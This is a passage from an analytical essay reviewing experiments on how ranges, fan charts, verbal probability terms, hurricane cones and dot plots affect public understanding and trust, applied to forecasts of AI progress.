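If half the effect fades each time, the total levels off at 0.1, which is small. If only a tenth fades, it reaches 0.5, which would be a large change in public mood. Researchers can't distinguish between these cases with a one-off experiment. They would have to show people forecasts over several weeks and question them again later.

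A warning about 2026 probably sounded absurd to many people in March 2024, but a warning about 2028 might not sound absurd now. Repeating Menon and Zhang's experiment with dates two, six and 36 years away would show whether disbelief explains the weak response. Menon and Zhang varied dates, and Hoes and Gilardi varied subjects, so neither team tested whether a higher probability alarms people more. A new experiment should also show some groups different probabilities of the same event, such as 1%, 5% and 20%.

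Averages can hide a frightened minority. An average rise of 0.05 points on a five-point scale could mean that everyone became very slightly more worried, or that one person in 80, which is over three million US adults, went from the bottom of the scale to the top. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average US worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. The average would be the same if every worker said 20% or if one in ten were certain of losing their job and the others said 11%, but only the second case would include people likely to make drastic decisions.

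Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026) gives some idea of the minority's size. In July, 61% of adults agreed that the rise of AI made them anxious, and 21% agreed strongly. But 48% were excited about its possibilities, so at least 9% were both. Pollsters have trouble measuring small groups. Roser mentions a poll open to anyone, in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew found 3% when it put the same question to a randomly recruited panel. A similar error could make a tiny group of terrified people look like a fifth of the population.

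An individual's opinion may matter less than an employer's or a government's. A British politician soon cited Hubinger's post, while ordinary voters' priorities barely moved. Managers can respond to an estimate by freezing hiring, and investors can sell shares the same morning. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) reports an experiment that showed German employers expert estimates of how far AI could automate the work of tax advisers, auditors and their assistants, beside the employers' own guesses, and then asked them about hiring, firing and wages. The expert estimates measure what AI could technically do, not how many jobs will be lost, a distinction that readers of the Iceberg Index missed. An employer who misses it could, without feeling alarmed, cut jobs that AI was never going to replace.

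## Experiments on ways to show uncertainty

People who publish numbers often leave out the range because they fear that admitting doubt will reduce readers' trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether it does in five British experiments with 5,780 people. Participants read a figure on its own, with a numerical range, or with a verbal caveat, then rated how much they trusted the number and the people who produced it.

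### Ranges and verbal caveats

The first experiment had 1,122 participants and used figures on unemployment, global warming and tigers in India. In the unemployment version, everyone read that an estimated 1,484,000 people were out of work. One group also saw "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", and another read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Figure alone | With a range | With a verbal caveat |
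|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The verbal caveat lowered trust in the number by a full point, while the drop with the range was small enough to be due to chance. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* suggests that people may overestimate the uncertainty when they get only a verbal reminder of it. That seems plausible, because the range was within 5% of the estimate, while "somewhat higher or lower" set no limit.

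The third experiment is evidence that a wide range can also leave trust in a number largely intact. It reported a fall in unemployment of 116,000 with a range of 17,000 to 215,000, which is nearly as wide, relative to its central figure, as METR's 2% to 39% around 19%. Trust in the number fell by only 0.1 points, again no more than chance could explain. The format of the range mattered more. Trust in the number fell by about half a point when the researchers wrote "±99,000" or gave the range without the central figure.

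The word "estimated" had no effect. The number seemed as certain to participants who read "an estimated 116,000" as to those who read "116,000". The word "around" also had no effect in the fourth experiment, which asked 1,050 people about migration. People who disliked immigration trusted the migration figures less, but they reacted to the ranges and caveats as everyone else did.

Across the four online experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a caveat lowered it by 0.55. The range had no detectable effect on trust in the source, but the caveat lowered it by 0.21 standard deviations.

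The fifth experiment ran on the live BBC News website in October 2019. The story reported that unemployment had risen from 3.8% to 3.9%, and some of the 1,531 readers who took part also saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Those who saw the range considered the figure slightly less certain than other readers did, but trusted it and the statisticians just as much. The range includes 3.8%, so the rise in the story may not have happened. The survey didn't ask whether readers had noticed this, so their trust doesn't show that they drew the right conclusion from the range.

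The second experiment also suggests that people don't look closely at ranges. Van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range while keeping the estimate and the data behind it the same, and participants found the number about equally uncertain each time. The narrow range was a 68% interval and the wide one a 99.99% interval, but participants saw the ends labelled only "minimum" and "maximum". A publisher could therefore halve a range without new evidence, and readers couldn't tell unless the publisher also gave the confidence level.

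These figures described the past or present, while many rough estimates about AI are forecasts. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) extended the work to COVID-19 statistics, with 10,519 people from several countries in the first study. Giving a range again lowered trust in the number only slightly, if at all, and did not change trust in the source. A further study found much the same for estimates of future cases. But disease forecasts start from counts of real cases, and AI Impacts points out that the British experiments did not test probabilities that express a belief, as most forecasts of AI catastrophe do.

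### The Bank of England's test of forecasts that miss

Participants in those experiments never found out whether the number was right. In *Anchors aweigh?*, a Bank of England working paper, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a forecast turns out to be wrong. In 2024, the economist Ben Bernanke had recommended that the Bank stop publishing its fan charts, which surround the forecast line with shaded bands that widen as uncertainty grows.

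The first part compared six ways of showing an inflation forecast to 300 members of the public and 75 experts. The box-and-whisker plot marks the middle half of the likely outcomes with a box and nearly all the rest with lines. The "speedometer" is a dial with a probability for each coloured zone. The dot plot shows the best guesses of nine forecasters. These are the adjusted results for the public:

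| Format | Ease of reading (1–7) | Found the most likely value | Gave the right probability for a range of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | 5.2 | 80% | Not shown in the chart |
| Fan chart | 4.4 | 79% | 50% |
| Range | 4.0 | 81% | 17% |
| Dot plot of forecasters | 4.2 | 78% | Not shown in the chart |
| Box and whisker | 3.9 | 74% | 42% |
| Speedometer | 3.5 | 86% | 42% |

Point forecasts were the easiest to read and the most misleading. Half of the public correctly said they couldn't tell how much uncertainty there was, but the other half saw little. More than three-quarters gave a probability, though neither the point forecast nor the dot plot contained one. McMahon and colleagues rank the fan chart first overall because people found it much easier to read than the speedometer, which scored slightly higher with the public on their combined measure of accuracy (0.73 against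 0.71 with equal weights). Only half of the public could read a probability from the fan chart, compared with about 80% of the experts. The scoring behind the range's 17% was a little strict, because the researchers marked some answers as wrong that they called "understandable".

The second part compared point forecasts with fan charts over four stages. The abstract gives 1,600 participants, but an appendix shows that 799 people took part and nearly all the 1,600 "participants" were two runs by the same person, one with each type of forecast. In each run, people predicted inflation for three years and earned more if they were accurate. This is how many were within half a percentage point of the best possible forecast for the last year:

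| Stage | What people had just seen | Share within half a point |
|---|---|---|
| A | Twelve years of inflation and past forecasts | 65% |
| B | The central bank's new forecast | 90% |
| C | Actual inflation in the first year, which missed the forecast | 65% |
| D | The bank's updated forecast | 84% |

One miss undid the forecast's entire effect, and the update restored most of it. A miss was "unlucky" if it took inflation away from where the bank expected it to end up. After the worst misses, which were unlucky, large and upward, people who had seen a fan chart stayed 0.25 percentage points closer to the best forecast than people who had seen only a line. The benefit was 0.12 points after large unlucky misses in either direction and 0.05 points after unlucky misses of any size. Across all misses, including lucky ones, the fan chart had no detectable benefit.

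The 0.25 may be too high because it comes from a model that uses each person's two runs, even though nobody saw the same kind of miss twice. When McMahon and colleagues compared different people with one another, the benefit was about 0.15, whether they used both runs or only the first. But fan charts also left people slightly further from the forecast before the miss, by 0.03 points in the main analysis and 0.05 in the first runs.

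The paper concludes that the gain is about five times the loss, but this compares the higher gain with the higher loss. Taking both figures from the same analysis gives a ratio of about eight (0.25/0.03) or three (0.15/0.05). If only the worst misses mattered, at least 12% of forecasts would have to miss that badly for the gain from fan charts to outweigh the loss on the first set of figures (0.031/0.253), and 34% on the second (0.051/0.151). By stage D, the two groups no longer differed detectably.

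This is also hard to apply to AI. The bank's forecasts in the experiment were the best possible, because the researchers had written the model that generated inflation, so people who relied on them less after a miss were making a mistake. The forecasts in *AI 2027* have no such guarantee, and when titotal found a bug in the model behind them, readers had good reason to trust it less. A fan chart would do harm if it kept people relying on a faulty model.

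Fan charts also affected how uncertain people thought the future was. Participants were asked for bounds that would "almost certainly include the true value". Without a fan, their average range was about 0.8 times as wide as the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of past values. If inflation follows a bell curve, a 95% range should be 2.9 times as wide as the interquartile range (3.92/1.35). A fan showing 70% of outcomes hardly changed the 0.8, and a fan showing 90% raised it to about 0.9, which is still less than a third of the 2.9. Overconfidence may not explain the whole gap, since participants earned more for narrower ranges if they contained the result.

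The questions in the appendix show that McMahon and colleagues also tested charts of *scenarios*, but this version of the paper leaves out the results. Those results would be especially useful to people who write scenarios like *AI 2027* and Citrini's memo.

### What readers think "likely" means

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) ties its probability words to numbers, so that "very likely" means a chance above 90%. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, summarises a test of this system with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. Participants read sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability the writers meant. One group saw only the words, with a table of definitions available, and the other also saw the numbers in the sentence. The percentages below are the shares of estimates that matched the IPCC's definition.

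| Term | IPCC definition | Words only | Words with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | Above 90% | 19% | 37% |

People read the probability terms as closer to 50% than intended. According to Fordham Now, the great majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%. Printing numerical ranges with the terms roughly doubled agreement for the two extreme terms, but most people still gave an estimate outside the printed range.

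Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, blame part of this on the definitions, which overlap. "Likely" officially covers everything from 66% to 100%, including all of "very likely". They ran a similar test with 924 people and sentences from US intelligence reports, whose terms have separate ranges. They asked for a minimum and a maximum, and measured

agreement = width of the overlap / total width of both ranges together.

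If the official range is 5–20% and a reader answers 1–15%, the ranges overlap by 10 points and together span 19, so agreement is 10/19, or 53%. Average agreement was 32% with words alone and 66% with the numbers in brackets. These figures aren't comparable with the table above, which counts single estimates, but the effect is in the same direction.

Numbers helped much less when they were placed outside the sentence. Wintle and colleagues also tested a link to a table and a note that appeared when readers hovered over the probability word, but neither improved agreement substantially. In the earlier IPCC study, participants opened the table only about one time in eight.

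Another remedy is to define the terms to match ordinary usage. Budescu reports that definitions based on how Americans used the words raised agreement among British and Australian readers from 26% to around 40%, without adding any numbers. The review *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* found that people put "very likely" at 84% on average, below the IPCC's minimum for the term. Other organisations have their own scales. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority and 60–90% at NATO. AI researchers have no common scale, so calling a milestone "likely" by 2027 could mean 60% to one reader and 90% to another.

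### The hurricane cone

When a hurricane approaches the United States, the National Hurricane Center publishes a map with a white cone that widens along the storm's forecast path. The agency's *Products and Services Update for 2026 Hurricane Season* (2026) explains that forecasters draw a circle around each forecast position, large enough to contain two-thirds of the agency's forecast errors over the past five years, and then join the circles. In 2026 the Atlantic circle for five days ahead has a radius of 200 nautical miles, 13 fewer than in 2025. The cone shows where the middle of the storm may go but not how large the storm is, and the middle ends up outside the circle about a third of the time.

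Many people misread the "cone of uncertainty" on storm forecast maps. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Evaluate Public Comprehension of the “Cone of Uncertainty” Graphic*, by Evans, Broad and colleagues, reports a 2019 survey in which 2,847 Florida residents were shown a cone. Forty-eight percent thought that forecasters predicted no damage outside it, and 48% thought that it showed every possible path of the storm. Forty-four percent believed they could tell the storm's size from the map.

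These were true-or-false questions, so someone who guessed would be wrong half the time. An error rate of 48% could mean that nearly half of Floridians hold a false belief about the cone, or that almost everyone was guessing. Some respondents probably weren't paying attention, since slightly more were "most worried" about a tropical depression (29%) than about a major hurricane (26%). Only 18% answered all five questions about the whole map correctly, though guessing would have given 3%. The survey shows that most people don't understand the cone well, but not how common each misreading is.

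Officials also make mistakes about the hurricane forecast cone. After Hurricane Ian killed more than 100 people in 2022, Florida's governor and the head of the federal emergency agency both wrongly said that Lee County had not been in the cone days before the storm, according to the Miami Herald. Even if the county had been just outside the cone, it could still have been in serious danger.

The National Hurricane Center is now testing a cone that should contain the middle of the storm 90% of the time at each forecast position. This fits the Bank of England result that people learned more about uncertainty from a 90% fan than from a 70% one. The drawback is that a larger cone will include more people whom the storm then misses. If errors follow a bell curve in every direction, a circle that catches 90% of them needs a radius about 45% larger than one that catches two-thirds.

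AI forecasts with shaded bands have the same problem. A reader who sees a 70% band from 2027 to 2035 may conclude that AI can't arrive in 2040, although the forecast leaves a 30% chance that the date falls outside the band. Printing "three times in ten, the result will fall outside this band" on the chart would at least show readers that this can happen.

### Counting dots and chances of winning

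A quantile dot plot shows a forecast as a small number of equally likely outcomes, often 20 dots worth 5% each. The reader counts the dots before a date to find the chance that the event happens by then. In the invented AGI forecast used earlier, five of the 20 dots would fall before the end of 2027 and ten before the end of 2030. In the Bank of England's dot plot, by contrast, each dot is a forecaster's best guess.

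Kay and colleagues introduced the dot display for bus arrival times in *When (ish) is My Bus?* (2016). People's probability estimates varied about 1.15 times as much with a smooth curve as with dots, a small advantage for the dots. Fernandes and colleagues (2018) paid people to decide when to leave for the bus. With a 50-dot display, participants earned 97% of the best possible payoff, five percentage points more than with a single predicted time. *MetaExplorer* (2023) cites several evaluations in which people drew better conclusions from dots than from intervals.

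Readers may need a display explained to them at first. In a pilot for *From Delays to Densities* (2024), participants found dots fuzzier than a smooth curve, but a second group ranked the dots as more concrete after an explanation. The best format also depends on the task. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020) compared dots, curves, intervals and animated outcomes, and the display that best helped people judge the size of an effect did not lead to the best decisions.

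Election forecasters can describe the same forecast as a share of the vote or as a chance of winning. If a candidate's expected share is v percent and the forecast error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ points, the chance of winning a two-way race is

Φ((v − 50)/σ).

With a standard deviation of 2 points, an expected vote share of 51% means a 69% chance of winning, 52% means 84% and 53% means 93%. Because small changes in vote share produce large changes in the chance of winning, a close race can look like a near-certain victory. A reader who mistakes the 84% for a vote share will expect a landslide. In *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Westwood, Messing and Lelkes found in experiments that forecasts given as chances of winning made people more certain of the result, confused many of them and made them less likely to vote.

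Forecasters can still publish the chance of winning, since readers who want to know who will win need it. Giving both numbers makes it harder to mistake one for the other. *In Dice We Trust* (Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested how trust in forecasts holds up over several simulated elections, some with surprising winners, and found that short text summaries and dot plots kept trust highest. None of these displays can repair a bad estimate of the error, though, and *Mundus vult decipi, ergo decipiatur* (2021) warns that even careful election charts assume that someone can estimate the uncertainty adequately.

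### Labels for provisional figures

A label such as "preprint" or "preliminary" tells readers that a result may change, but only if they know what the label means. *Caution, Preprint!* (Wingen, Berkessel and Dohle, 2022) tested this in five studies in Germany and the United States. Without an explanation, non-scientists found results in preprints as credible as results in peer-reviewed articles. They found preprint results less credible when a short text explained that other scientists hadn't yet checked preprints. So a one-word label is likely to fail for the same reason that "estimated" did.

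Labels also have to be repeated in news coverage, and some of those on real AI releases were not. *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty in an Age of COVID-19* (Fleerackers and colleagues, 2022) examined how online media covered COVID-19 preprints early in the pandemic. Only about half of the stories mentioned that the work was a preprint, unreviewed, preliminary or in need of confirmation, even though the disease was deadly and many journalists knew that the science was changing weekly.

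Statistics offices have used such labels for years. Britain's Office for National Statistics marks figures as "official statistics in development" while it tests the method. It put this label on its main employment survey in February 2024, when it resumed publishing results after suspending them because too few people were responding. The National Hurricane Center ran the current version of its forecast cone as an experimental product for two seasons, collected comments and then made it official.

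Offices also publish their revisions. A revision table lists every estimate for each period, so anyone can see how far first estimates usually move. Suppose the first growth estimates for four quarters were 0.3%, 0.5%, 0.2% and 0.4%, and the later ones were 0.5%, 0.4%, 0.5% and 0.6%. The revisions are +0.2, −0.1, +0.3 and +0.2 points. Their average is +0.15, so first estimates tend to be too low, and their average size, ignoring sign, is 0.2. The office can then release the next first estimate with the note "past figures have changed by 0.2 points on average, usually upwards", which is far more informative than the label "provisional".

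Readers can do the same calculation with the AI Futures Project's log. Between April 2025 and April 2026, Lifland's median for AGI moved by two years, two years, roughly zero and a year and a half, an average of about 1.4 years per update. A one-year change would not surprise a reader who knew this. But past revisions are a poor guide if the evidence changes suddenly.

Even large revisions can be received calmly when a statistics office explains them. In September 2023, the British office raised its figure for growth in 2021 from 7.6% to 8.7%. The new data showed that the economy had regained its pre-pandemic size by the end of that year, whereas earlier figures had put it 1.2% below. Politicians complained, but the office kept to its schedule. On 1 August 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its job figures for May and June by a combined 258,000 in a routine revision. President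 Trump dismissed the head of the bureau the same day and claimed without evidence that it had rigged the numbers. Fair-minded readers can judge a change from the revision history, but a hostile reader can still treat the change as proof of dishonesty.

### One estimate in six forms

Suppose a forecaster in February 2026 wanted to predict the longest 50% time horizon of any AI at the end of the year. METR had just estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubled every five months, it would quadruple to 48 hours in ten months.

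There are two sources of uncertainty here. The interval for Opus 4.6 stretches 1.18 doublings below the estimate and 2.46 above it. If the doubling time could be anywhere from four to seven months, that adds 0.57 doublings of doubt below and 0.5 above. Assuming that the two are independent and that both are 95% ranges, the limits for December are roughly

48 / 2^√(1.18² + 0.57²) ≈ 19 hours and 48 × 2^√(2.46² + 0.5²) ≈ 270 hours.

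The headlines in this table are invented, but they follow the kinds of shortening that happened to real estimates.

| Form | What the forecaster releases | What a headline might say | What remains | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 48 hours | AI to handle 48-hour tasks by December | The best guess | All the uncertainty |
| Rounded point | About 50 hours | AI to handle 50-hour tasks by December | The best guess, less exact | "About", and the range |
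| Range | 48 hours (95% range: 19 to 270) | AI could handle 270-hour tasks by December | One end of the range | The best guess and the other end |
| Fan chart | A rising line with shaded bands | AI task length to quadruple by December | The line, or the whole picture in a screenshot | The bands, if only the text travels |
| Words with numbers | Likely (65%) to exceed 40 hours | AI likely to handle week-long tasks by December | The direction | The 65%, and how far above or below |
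| What would change it | 48 hours, or 32 if doubling slows to seven months | AI to handle 48-hour tasks by December | The best guess | The condition |

All six headlines also leave out the 50% success rate. The fifth form makes that omission more likely because it already contains a percentage. A reader could easily mistake 65%, the forecaster's confidence, for the AI's success rate.

Rounding is easy and removes some false precision, but it can introduce errors. Converting 48 hours to "two days" is wrong if the estimate refers to working time, where 48 hours is six eight-hour days. The meaning of "likely" depends on which scale the reader has in mind, since 65% counts as likely for NATO but falls just below the IPCC's threshold. The probability of exceeding a threshold can also change a lot when the best guess changes. If the best guess rose from 48 hours to 60, the chance of exceeding 40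 hours would rise from 65% to about 81%.

A fan chart has an advantage over text because its shaded bands stay visible in screenshots, which is how people mostly shared METR's chart. But the choice of scale changes how the uncertainty looks. On a linear scale, the band widens from about 60 hours in February to 250 in December, and looks like a fan. On the logarithmic scale METR often uses, it hardly widens, because the top is about 12 times the bottom in February and 14 times in December. The logarithmic version usefully shows that most of the uncertainty is about how capable AI is *now*.

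The sixth form, a condition, works least well in a headline but is the most useful once new results come in. If the next models show a doubling time of seven months, a reader who kept the release can work out that the forecast should fall to 32 hours, and the forecaster can revise it without seeming to retreat. Unlike the range, a condition doesn't show how wrong the forecast might be if nothing unusual happens.

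### What the experiments have not tested

Most of these experiments were about inflation, unemployment, hurricanes, buses, elections or disease. Their readers had some experience of the subject, and the publishers usually had years of past errors to calculate a range from. An estimate of when AI will automate research has neither advantage. Menon and Zhang, and Hoes and Gilardi, both used claims about AI but didn't compare ways of showing uncertainty. None of the studies here tested belief and plausibility ranges for extinction risk.

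Nearly all of the experiments showed people the original wording or chart, but most readers of an AI estimate see a headline, post or screenshot that someone else made from it. Fleerackers and colleagues counted which caveats reached the news, but didn't compare different ways of writing them.

An experiment could test both how journalists retell an estimate and what their readers understand. Researchers would give journalists the same AI estimate in one of the six forms, chosen at random, and ask each for a headline and a short post. New readers would see only the headline or post and then state the best guess and the range as they understood them. The results could reverse the ranking found in the laboratory. For example, if a fan chart gives 60% of its readers the right idea but only 20% of retellings include it, 12% of the final audience would get the right idea. If a plain sentence works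 for only 30% of readers but appears in 80% of retellings, the figure would be 24%.
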